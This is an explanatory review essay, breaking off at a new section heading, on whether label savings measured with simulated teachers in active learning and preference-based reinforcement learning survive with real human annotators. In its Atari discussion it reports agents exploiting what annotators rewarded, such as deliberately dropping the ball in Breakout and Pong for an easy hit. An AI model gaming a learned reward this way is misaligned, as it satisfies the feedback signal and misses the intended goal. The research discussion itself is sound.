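# How often feedback-efficiency gains measured with simulated teachers hold up with real people

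## Simulated teachers, feedback efficiency and what it means for a gain to hold up

Some machine-learning systems learn from answers that people give during training. For example, a person might label a sentence as praise or complaint, or watch two clips of a simulated robot and pick the better one. Each request for an answer is a query, and whoever answers it is the teacher. Queries take time and money, so researchers look for methods that need fewer of them. Feedback efficiency is the performance a method reaches for a given amount of feedback, measured in labels, time or money.

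Researchers usually develop these methods with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the queries in place of a person, and report how many labels a new method saves compared with an older one. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that user studies are expensive and complicated, while synthetic answers let researchers run many experiments cheaply and compare methods consistently. They also think such tests are insufficient on their own, since people tire, misunderstand the task and disagree with one another.

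Researchers fall into roughly three groups on simulated teachers. Some consider a simulated teacher that is always right good enough for developing methods, some think it is misleading, and others build simulated teachers that make mistakes.

*Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study of how to mark simple noun phrases in text, observed that most published experiments of its kind were "simulations of an idealized situation". The study then tested the procedure live with seven graduate students. They waited about three minutes between batches while a server chose the next sentences, a delay that would not affect a simulated teacher.

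### Two ways of learning from a teacher

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples the teacher labels. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual procedure for text, which starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, a small labelled "seed" set and a separate test set. Researchers train a model on the seed set. A selection rule then picks a batch from the pool, annotators label it, and the researchers add it to the training data and retrain the model. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the money runs out.

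Most selection rules are designed to pick examples that the model will learn from. The most common family, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. The usual baseline is random sampling, which runs the same cycle but draws the examples at random. Kohl, Krämer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scoping Review of Active Learning Strategies and their Evaluation Environments* that an unsuitable rule can do worse than random sampling.

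To simulate a teacher, researchers take a data set that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the method selects that example. The stored labels act as a scripted oracle, a simulated teacher that always answers correctly. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes the standard assumption as a single annotator who is "omnipresent and omniscient". Margatina and Aletras point out that simulations also treat every example as taking equally long to label. They add that researchers often use the hidden labels to choose a seed set with a convenient mix of classes, which nobody starting from unlabelled text could do.

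Preference-based reinforcement learning asks for comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to collect as much of it as possible. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned one from people instead, with three processes running side by side:

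1. The agent acts according to its current policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does.
2. The system picks pairs of segments, clips of behaviour one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person prefers one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Its output then serves as the reward on which the policy trains.

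As the policy changes, it produces new behaviour and so new segments to compare. Here too, the learner can choose its queries. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the predicted rewards added up over all the steps of segment A. The model's probability that a person prefers A to B is

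P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. They train the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a plain choice between two segments, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case the network needs more correction.

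A scripted oracle for this setting needs a task whose true reward function the experimenters know and the agent does not. The oracle adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. If one three-step segment has rewards of 2, 0 and 1 and another has 1, 1 and 0, the sums are 3 and 2, so the oracle picks the first. It would pick the first just as reliably if the sums were 2.01 and 2.00, a difference that a person watching two short clips could easily miss. The oracle also answers at once, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors averaged three to five seconds per query and spent between half an hour and five hours on each experiment.

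Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this arrangement into a benchmark, *B-Pref*. They multiply the true summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula by a constant, β. As β grows without limit, the teacher approaches the oracle, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. Because the true reward is known, they can also score the trained agent exactly, using its normalised return, which is its average true reward divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. To measure feedback efficiency, they compare normalised returns as they vary the number of queries a method may make.

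### What counts as a saving

Suppose a new method needs n_method labels to reach some level of performance, and its baseline needs n_baseline labels to reach the same level. Then

label saving = 1 − n_method / n_baseline

If the new method needs 400 labels and random sampling needs 1,000, the label saving is 60%. This is the sort of number that appears in abstracts. But a method that hunts for informative examples may well hunt out hard ones. Margatina and Aletras note that examples which are hard for a classifier are often hard for people as well. If t stands for the average time per query,

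time saving = 1 − (n_method × t_method) / (n_baseline × t_baseline)

Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to answer a randomly drawn query, and a new method that chooses its queries needs 400 labels instead of 1,000. If a chosen query also takes 10 seconds, the time saving equals the label saving, 60%. If it takes 20 seconds, the new method uses 8,000 seconds of the person's time instead of 10,000, and the time saving falls to 20%. At 25 seconds the two methods take equally long, and above that the new method is slower. In general, a method that needs 2.5 times fewer labels saves time only if its queries take less than 2.5 times as long to answer.

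How much money a project saves depends on how it pays its annotators. If it pays by the label, it saves the full 60% however long they take, unless they ask for a higher rate, whereas a project that pays by the hour saves only on the time it cuts.

Kaufmann and colleagues say that comparing methods by the number of labels needed to reach a given performance is not fair, because some choices make the task harder for the person and others make it easier. Researchers have been slow to act on this. Kohl and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on active learning for entity recognition, the task of finding names and other marked items in text. Sixty of them reported the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, but fewer than four used annotation time. How long people take to answer chosen queries has to be measured, and some studies have measured it, but most papers that report a saving include no such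 measurements.

A label saving compares how many labels each method needs to reach the same level of performance. Many papers instead compare final performance after a fixed number of labels, or the area under the learning curve, which averages performance over the whole label budget. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Late in training, when both learning curves are nearly flat, a lead of one percentage point may correspond to hundreds of labels. If the baseline never reaches the chosen level, the label saving has no definite value.

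### Four levels of holding up

"It works with real people" can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which. From weakest to strongest:

1. The method works with people at all. A system that trains on human answers learns the task.
2. The method still beats its baseline when people answer the queries for both.
3. The method keeps the size of its gain in labels.
4. The method keeps the gain in time or money.

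Each level is usually harder to reach than the one before, and evidence that a gain holds up at a lower level is weak evidence that it holds up at a higher one. But a method whose queries people find unusually easy could still save time even if it lost part of its advantage in labels.

Retained gain puts a number on the size of what survives:

retained gain = (method − baseline, with people) / (method − baseline, with the simulated teacher)

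When the gain is expressed as a saving, the retained gain is the saving with people divided by the saving in simulation. If a method saves 60% of labels in simulation and 45% with people, its retained gain is 0.75. A value of 1 means the full gain carried over, a value between 0 and 1 means it shrank, 0 means it vanished, and a negative value means the baseline did better with people.

Values above 1 are also possible. Margatina and Aletras argue that simulation might understate the benefit of active learning, because published data sets have often been carefully filtered, which leaves examples so alike that picking them at random works nearly as well as choosing them. They also give the opposite argument, that convenient choices such as the balanced seed set make the method look better than it is. They lean towards the first argument, but only as a hypothesis.

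When the simulated gain is small, a little noise in either comparison changes the ratio a lot, and most human studies are noisy because they have few participants. For the ratio to be meaningful, both comparisons must use the same measure, the same number of queries and the same length of training.

### The design that measures transfer

Retained gain is calculated from four quantities, so measuring it takes four sets of runs, with each of two methods tested with both simulated teachers and real people. An experiment that omits any of these sets measures something other than retained gain.

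Christiano and colleagues, for example, trained agents on simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from the oracle. This shows how well human answers can replace perfect ones, but not whether one method's lead over another holds up when people replace the oracle. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that a method called R4 performed only slightly differently with ratings from eight people than with simulated ratings, but a rival method's performance might also have stayed about the same, or improved, with human ratings.

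In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) tested their method, SDP, with both a simulated teacher and real people. SDP collects behaviour from an agent acting at random and gives all of it the lowest possible reward, so the reward model can learn from examples of bad behaviour before anyone answers a query. With a simulated teacher, they added SDP to four existing algorithms on nine tasks. It significantly improved performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly reduced it in none. They then asked 16 people to compare clips in two pole-balancing tasks, with 40 or 48 comparisons per run. Each participant taught both SDP and PEBBLE, a standard algorithm. SDP did significantly better in both tasks, on final performance or on area under the learning curve.

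That is good evidence for the second level, but the study is less informative about the size of the gain. Muslimani and Taylor report that SDP performed consistently with human and simulated teachers in one task, Cartpole-swingup, but showing that the gain was retained requires the same comparison for PEBBLE. One also can't simply divide the human result by the main benchmark result, because the benchmark runs on that task lasted 500,000 training steps and the human runs lasted 300,000.

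The full design is rare because it is expensive. Each method chooses its own queries, so the answers people gave to one method can't be reused for another. Margatina and Aletras conclude that a proper evaluation would repeat the entire cycle of training, selection and annotation for every method with real annotators, which they call prohibitive for academic research. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) observe in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that practitioners running a real annotation project can't try out alternative strategies either. Practitioners buy their labels once, so they don't find out what random sampling would have achieved.

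### Why a count of cases is not a success rate

The percentage of published human tests in which the gain held up would mean little, because the tests are not a random sample of methods.

Many methods are never tested with human teachers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Their list shows 22 studies with such tests and 23 without, but one paper appears in both groups, so it is safer to say "about half". The group without such tests includes all four algorithms to which Muslimani and Taylor added SDP, one of which is PEBBLE. Eighteen entries give the number of participants, which ranges from 4 to 143 with a median of 19.

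Robotics looks similar. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 papers on robots that work alongside people, including only papers with real participants. They class ten as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger studies. The participants in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users.

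Researchers also choose which methods and tasks to test with people after seeing the simulated results. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing ways of training language models on feedback, reports results for a range of methods both in simulation and with people. It has no human results for two methods, Quark and Binary Reward Conditioning, because they had underperformed during development. Leaving them out was a sensible use of the budget, but it means we don't know whether people would have rated them higher. Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent can learn from few comparisons, to limit the time participants had to spend. A saving in feedback would matter most on harder tasks, which need hundreds or thousands of answers.

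Selective publication can also make gains look more reliable than they are. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) gives a hypothetical example in which ten teams try the same promising idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. Two see an improvement, one of them by luck, and both publish, so a reader who counts papers finds two successes and no failures. It is unknown how much this happens with human tests of feedback efficiency, but there are figures from a neighbouring field. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined abstracts on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

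Published evaluations of active learning in practical use are rare and probably omit negative results, so Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. The survey covered 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Respondents judged 91% of the projects successful, but found active learning itself effective in only 67%. These are impressions from volunteers, many of whom the researchers had approached because they had published on active learning, and few could have known how much annotation random sampling would have required.

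Selection can also favour failures, because a researcher who suspects that simulated gains are illusory has good reason to run a human test and publish a failure. Since selection can work in either direction, it is hard to tell even which way a simple count is biased.

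## The case that scripted teachers are good enough for developing methods

The argument for scripted teachers starts with the fact that testing with people is expensive. To find out which of two methods learns from fewer labels, researchers have to run both many times, on several tasks and under equal conditions. A program can answer the queries in all these runs. Margatina and Aletras criticize simulation but still call it "indispensable for developing new methods".

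### Why development takes many runs

Two runs of the same method can end very differently because chance decides the network's starting weights and much of what the agent experiences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant. If one group had been labelled "new method" and the other "baseline", readers would have mistaken this difference for an improvement.

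Active learning has the same problem. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) tested margin sampling, which picks the examples where the model's two likeliest answers are closest in probability. Over 100 runs on one data set, it beat random sampling on average. But papers often report only about three to five runs, and when they averaged that many runs chosen at random from the 100, some averages were worse than random sampling and others were much better. Averages of 50 runs were stable, so their benchmark repeats every experiment 50 times.

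With human labellers, 50 runs of one method on that data set would take 20,000 labels at the budget of 400 per run, or about 56 hours of work at ten seconds a label. The benchmark covers eleven methods and nine data sets. In a smaller example from Margatina and Aletras, comparing five selection rules over ten rounds, with five seeds and five data sets, requires training 1,250 models.

Scripted teachers also make failures easier to explain. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a scripted teacher, or oracle, for most of their experiments. If an agent trained on oracle labels plays badly, either the reward model has failed to fit the labels or the agent has failed to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more causes, since the annotator may make mistakes or may want something other than a high score. Some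 of the benefit of a known right answer comes from the benchmark task, though, because researchers can still check an agent's true score when people do the labelling.

A scripted teacher also treats every method the same way. In one of Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular. A disruption like that would make a comparison unfair if it affected the baseline but not the new method.

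Paying people to label costs less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same run. Ibarz and colleagues tested three ways of learning from preferences, each with four label budgets, in nine games, with three runs of each combination. Their label counts add up to about 1.06 million, all from an oracle. At the 750 labels an hour that they assume for a person, the same number of human labels would take about 1,400 hours and cost about $10,000 at the same wage.

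A large laboratory could pay that, but organising the work would be harder. When people did the labelling for Ibarz and colleagues, new clips needed labels about every six hours, so a full run would take roughly ten days. Each run produces its own clips, so the researchers would have to collect labels again after fixing a bug or changing a setting.

Simulation is useful for ruling methods out, because a method that doesn't help with a perfect teacher probably won't help with an imperfect one. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, dropped Christiano and colleagues' rule for choosing queries after finding that it did no better than choosing at random. This reasoning doesn't apply to methods designed to cope with wrong answers, which have nothing to correct when every answer is right.

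Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance, but not any systematic difference between people and programs. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, call programmed teachers "excellent for producing statistical significance", but say it is unclear when the results apply to human teachers. They suspect that a method tuned on automated teachers would need changes before people could use it well. Fifty runs with an oracle can show precisely which method learns best from an oracle. To claim more than that, defenders of scripted teachers need evidence that agents learn in much the same way from people.

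### How people compared with the oracle

Christiano and colleagues provided the first substantial evidence of this kind for deep reinforcement learning. In eight simulated robotics tasks, they compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle answers, so they could estimate how many oracle answers a human answer was worth. For example, if 700 human answers do only as well as 350 oracle answers, human feedback is half as efficient as oracle feedback.

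Human feedback was between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's, depending on the task, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. There it did significantly better, apparently because contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks.

These results are less secure than they look. Each oracle curve averages five runs, while each human curve shows only one. Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm for these tasks that Henderson and colleagues later ran on HalfCheetah, where even two five-run averages diverged by chance. On the Reacher and Cheetah tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short.

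The set-up also made it easy for people to agree with the oracle. Christiano and colleagues removed the original tasks' penalties for large torques (twisting forces at the robot's joints), which a person can't see in a video. They also gave contractors a written criterion for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to look first at how far its centre moved to the right, then use its height to break near-ties. The experiment was a reasonable test of whether people can apply a stated criterion to short clips, but it is weaker evidence about users who bring their own idea of good behaviour.

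Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per game in seven Atari games. In most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. They suggest the shortfall may have come from contractors' errors, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, or the uneven rate at which labels arrived. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people did better than the oracle because they rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each game had only one run with human feedback, compared with three with the oracle.

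Ibarz and colleagues retested six of these games and added three that are hard to explore. They used a different learning algorithm and started each agent from recordings of an expert player. Contractors supplied 3,400 or 6,800 labels. Human and oracle labels gave similar performance in most games. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider, probably because the annotators rewarded useful intermediate steps.

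Ibarz and colleagues could partly explain the three bad results:

- **Breakout and Pong:** annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Sometimes the agent could do well by their standard if it dropped the ball and got an easy hit on the restart.
- **Montezuma's Revenge:** annotators punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The game is also unusually sensitive to labelling errors.

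Annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the clips. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by adding errors to the oracle's answers. Error rates in that range had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Both this method and Christiano and colleagues' allow for some errors by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The failures in Breakout and Pong came from what people chose to reward, and more runs with the oracle would not have revealed them.

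The two studies' results also differ on individual games. People beat the oracle in Enduro in 2017 but only about equalled it in 2018, when they also no longer did poorly in Qbert. These differences may come from the new algorithm and the expert recordings, or from luck. One human run per game is too few to tell.

In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger conclusion from a smaller test, that scripted labels could replace human ones in their other experiments. In their method, one policy proposes intermediate goals, a second policy carries them out, and the teacher compares pairs of proposed goals. They collected human labels on two tasks, finding a way through four rooms and pushing a block with a robot arm. The human labels differed from the scripted ones in 10% to 20% of cases, yet the agents learned at a comparable speed from either, and faster than without feedback.

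This test also compared only one human run with five scripted runs, and the method may not depend much on its labels. In another of their experiments, an agent without feedback needed about 3,500 training episodes to succeed every time. About 180 labels cut this to roughly 1,800 episodes, and some 2,800 labels cut it only to about 1,400. If fifteen times as many labels help so little, it is unsurprising that the method can tolerate a fifth of them being different. Zhou and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to the fact that the policy that carries out the goals never learns from the labels. A method that relies on feedback for everything it learns might be much less tolerant.

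### Whether an advantage would survive

All three studies mainly test one method with different teachers, so they are good evidence only for the first level of holding up. Zhou and colleagues also show that human feedback worked better than no feedback. That comparison doesn't require a second set of human labels, because the baseline has no teacher.

To see how a label saving could change when people answer for both methods, let e stand for the value of one human answer to a method, measured in oracle answers. If e is 0.5, the method needs twice as many answers from people as from the oracle. Then

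label saving with people = 1 − (n_method / e_method) / (n_baseline / e_baseline)

where n_method and n_baseline are the numbers of oracle labels that the two methods need. Suppose again that a new method needs 400 oracle labels and its baseline needs 1,000, a saving of 60%. The saving with people depends on how much each method loses:

| Value of a human answer to the new method | Value to the baseline | Human labels needed, new method and baseline | Label saving | Retained gain |
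|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 800 and 2,000 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 800 and 1,000 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 400 and 2,000 | 80% | 1.33 |

The values 0.5 and 1 are the ends of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported for most of their robotics tasks. That range shows variation across tasks, and two methods on the same task might differ much less. Christiano and colleagues measured the range for only one method, so we can't tell from their results which row of the table is closest to the truth.

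A defender of scripted teachers can reply that human errors should hurt all methods about equally, so the feedback saving would hold up with real people. This is plausible when two methods use similar questions and differ only in how they learn from the answers, but less so when one of them selects uncertain cases, because people may find those harder to judge.

Neither of the Atari studies tested this reply. Christiano and colleagues compared versions of their method, such as those with selected or random queries and with one reward model or several, but they used only oracle labels for these comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues report that expert recordings typically halve the human time needed to reach a given performance. However, people labelled clips only for the version with recordings, so the estimate of time saved comes from oracle labels. Without the recordings, human labels might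 have done even worse in Breakout and Pong, making the true saving larger, or they might have done better.

### What later tests added

The Atari and robotics results are now eight or nine years old, and later researchers have compared human and scripted teachers more directly. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found high rates of disagreement between the two on all the tasks it examined, and warned that scripted evaluation can be misleading. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), the new method had the best average results with both kinds of teacher. But one baseline did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the new method's results stayed similar, so the scripted test exaggerated the new method's lead over that baseline.

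Researchers still commonly compare methods using scripted teachers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, from January 2026, compares its method with four others on six tasks using simulated ratings and preferences. Some researchers now also compare their method with the baselines using feedback from real people. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors supplied 500 comparisons for each of two robot-arm tasks. On the door-opening task, one version of the method significantly outperformed every baseline.

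The most direct challenge comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which compared actively chosen queries with random ones for several ways of learning a reward model. With oracle labels and the best rule for choosing queries, the active version of every method beat its random version, but with crowd-sourced human labels, none did. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labels mixed the preferences of many people, which their methods were not designed to handle. If so, active queries might still help when one person answers them all.

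## The case that perfect simulated teachers mislead

Critics of scripted teachers have a more general explanation than Zhou and Biyik's for why active queries might lose their advantage with people. To learn as much as possible from few queries, a method picks ones whose answers it can't predict. This works well with an oracle, which is right about hard queries as often as about easy ones. But people often struggle with the same queries as the learner, so the method may pick the queries they answer least reliably.

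Some information theory shows how much this can matter. If a learner considers two answers equally likely, a correct answer provides one bit of information. If the teacher is right only with probability p, the answer provides

information = 1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a learner considers two answers to a query equally likely, an oracle, meaning a teacher who is always right, provides 1 bit of information by answering. A teacher who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits on average, one who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits, and one who is guessing provides none. A correct answer to an easier query, for which the learner already gives one answer an 80% chance, provides 0.72 bits on average, so a learner developed with an oracle will prefer the harder query. But if people always get the easier query right and get the harder one right 75% of the time, the easier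 query is nearly four times as informative.

Human error affects random sampling less than it affects the new method because many randomly drawn examples are easy. Such error could therefore reduce how much feedback the new method saves.

### Queries that the learner constructs

The earliest clear case comes from neural network research. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) described a learner that could make up any input and query an oracle for the correct output. It was meant to replace backpropagation, the usual training method, which gradually adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors and at the time often got stuck.

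Each hidden unit in their networks divides the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary, like a line across a sheet of paper. The learner finds these boundaries one at a time:

1. It takes two examples from different classes. At least one boundary must cross the straight line between them.
2. It asks the oracle about the midpoint. If the midpoint belongs to the same class as the first example, a boundary crosses the half nearer the second example. Otherwise one crosses the other half.
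3. It keeps halving. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the original distance.
4. It finds more points on the same boundary, one for each dimension of the input, and solves a set of equations for the unit's weights.

The query method worked very well on artificial tasks. For a target network with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while backpropagation fitted only 90% of its training data after 150 hours. The query method also learned to tell, with 99.7% accuracy, whether a string of 200 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Baum and Lang called such methods "essential to the future of connectionism", a term then used for neural-network research.

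They reported computing time but didn't count the queries. With 200 inputs and ten queries per point, a single hidden unit takes about 2,000 queries. A program can easily answer that many, but it would be a lot of work for a person even if every query were easy.

Two years later, Lang and Baum replaced the oracle with people in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (1992). The task was to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 7. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a blur. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount that people gave very inconsistent answers about such images. They add that this is normal, since psychologists have found that people are generally inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept.

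*Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) reports that Lang and Baum expected mistakes, so they built an interface in which people scanned through the images with a mouse and clicked on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". Three algorithms that instead received additional examples from the data set all beat the query method, and only a "random bisector" baseline did worse than it. Lang and Baum suggested that finding the boundary image was beyond human competence.

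To see why the method is so vulnerable, suppose people can't tell the two digits apart anywhere in the middle fifth of the line between them. In a ten-step search, the first midpoint falls inside that fifth, the next two outside it, and nearly all the rest inside it, so most of the answers are guesses. Clicking directly on the boundary takes less work, but the click can still land anywhere in that fifth, and the method then solves its equations as if every point were exact.

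The artificial tasks of 1990 could not have exposed this problem, because a target network defined the correct output for every possible input. A blur between a 5 and a 7 has no correct label, but even an oracle made from a good digit classifier would have hidden the problem, because it would have labeled every blur consistently.

In the 1992 experiment, the gain did not hold up at the second level, because the method did worse than its baselines when people answered its queries. The experiment doesn't give a retained gain, because the simulated results came from different tasks. The baselines used stored labels rather than labels from the same people, but this probably matters little, since people read ordinary digits very reliably.

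Constructed queries can still work when the teacher isn't a person. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments. Even an odd mixture of chemicals gave a clear answer, because the yeast either grew or didn't.

Theorists also looked for algorithms that could cope with human teachers. Angluin and colleagues let the teacher say "I don't know" and, in one version of their model, let the learner classify those inputs in any way. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) assumed that answers near the boundary could be wrong. They extended one of Baum's algorithms, for classes bounded by two planes, to handle these errors. They reasoned that typical examples don't come from the boundary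 region, so a learner can do well without knowing exactly where the boundary is. This suggests that the problem in 1992 came less from asking people questions than from using an algorithm that needed perfect answers.

### Choosing from real examples

The more common solution was to choose queries from real data instead of constructing them. Settles describes two versions. In one, examples arrive one by one and the learner decides whether to ask about each. In the other, now the usual procedure, the learner picks from a large pool. Either way, the teacher sees a digit that somebody wrote, which has a correct label because the writer meant a particular digit.

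Choosing queries from real examples removes the meaningless ones but leaves many of the difficult ones, because the learner still looks for hard cases. Settles illustrates uncertainty sampling with 400 points from two classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points was 70% accurate, and one trained on 30 points near its boundary was 90% accurate. In digit recognition, the points near the boundary would be sloppy 5s that look like 7s.

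Real pools also contain bad examples. Margatina and Aletras cite research on answering questions about images, in which eight active-learning methods failed to beat random sampling because they kept choosing groups of outliers. In a later study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, uncertainty-based methods also did poorly, but they beat random sampling once the researchers removed the outliers. Margatina and Aletras point out that annotators in a real project could throw out such examples, while a simulation normally reveals a stored label for each one. In this case, a simulated teacher makes active learning look worse than it might be with people.

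### A return to generated images

Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, returned to constructed queries with much better image generation. Their system starts from a real image the classifier is uncertain about and generates a row of images around it in which, for example, a 0 gradually turns into an 8. The annotator marks where the class changes and labels the starting image. The system then trains the classifier to separate the labelled images and to place its boundary close to the marks.

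Marking a point of change is much like what Lang and Baum's subjects did. But Huijser and van Gemert's classifier only has to pass near the marks, not exactly through them, and it also gets an ordinary label with every query.

For their large experiments, they used a machine teacher, a classifier trained on all the stored labels. Over 150 queries, boundary marking significantly beat ordinary labelling on all three data sets and with all four selection rules. They then tested both methods with both the machine and a human annotator, but for only ten queries per run. The table gives the area under the learning curve (maximum 10), averaged over 15 repetitions.

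| Task | Machine, ordinary labels | Machine, boundary marks | Human, ordinary labels | Human, boundary marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 8 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Photographed house numbers, 0 or 8 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Shoes or handbags | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

Boundary marking still led on every task with human answers, though the lead was statistically significant only for handwritten digits. The retained gains are 1.5 for handwritten digits and 1 for the other two tasks, but these figures mean little because the scores are given to one decimal place, so a lead of 0.1 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.2. Replacing the simulated teacher with a person lowered every score by 0.3 to 0.6, which is at least as much as the largest lead of one method over the other. Huijser and van Gemert think the simulated teacher did better because it was the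 same type of classifier as the learner.

They also asked ten people to mark the same ten rows of images for each task. The annotators saw no change of class in 8 of the 30 rows, including five of the ten for shoes and handbags. On average, their marks differed from the mean mark by about four images for handwritten digits, one for house numbers and nine for shoes and handbags.

To test how much such differences matter, Huijser and van Gemert added random errors to the machine's marks in the 150-query experiments. Errors with a standard deviation of one image left 88% of the lead for house numbers. The lead disappeared on both digit tasks at four images, and on shoes and handbags at five. If human marks vary as much as these annotators' did, most of the gain should remain for house numbers and little or none on the other two tasks. The human test was too short to check this prediction, and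 its one significant result was for handwritten digits, where little or no gain was predicted.

Huijser and van Gemert recommend their method for projects that pay by the task. They don't claim that it saves time. Showing that would require timing annotators, as other researchers have done.

### Seven students as teachers

*Rule Writing or Annotation* used real sentences and reported both a saving in simulation and the results of a live experiment. The learner trained three models on different parts of the labelled data and picked the 50 sentences on which they disagreed most. With stored labels, this method needed about half as much data as working through the sentences in order.

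In the live experiment, the seven graduate students first practised on up to 50 sentences, seeing the correct answer after each. Each student then marked ten batches of 50, averaging 17 minutes per batch. The resulting systems did better than rules that other students wrote by hand, even though the comparison included only the best six of 17 rule writers. The difference was significant for at least the first two and a half hours of work.

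This is good evidence that active learning works with people and can be a better use of their time than writing rules. It doesn't show that the halving of data carried over, because the live experiment had a different baseline from the simulation, and no students marked sentences in order or at random.

The study did show a limit that the simulation had hidden, the students' own accuracy. When the students marked 100 ordinary test sentences, their F1 scores against the stored labels ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. The systems trained on their work scored close to their teachers, and the study treats each student's score as effectively a ceiling. The same learning algorithm had previously reached 92.0 with stored labels, and only two of the seven students scored higher than that. For the other five, the number of labels saved in reaching 92.0 might be undefined, since neither active learning nor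 its baseline would be likely to reach that score.

A ceiling that applies to both methods doesn't necessarily change which one is better. To know whether active learning loses more, we would need to know whether the students made more mistakes on the sentences the learner chose. We can't learn this from the scores on the test sentences, because those sentences were a random sample. Later studies have examined annotators' errors more directly.

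### Fatigue, misunderstanding, delay and disagreement

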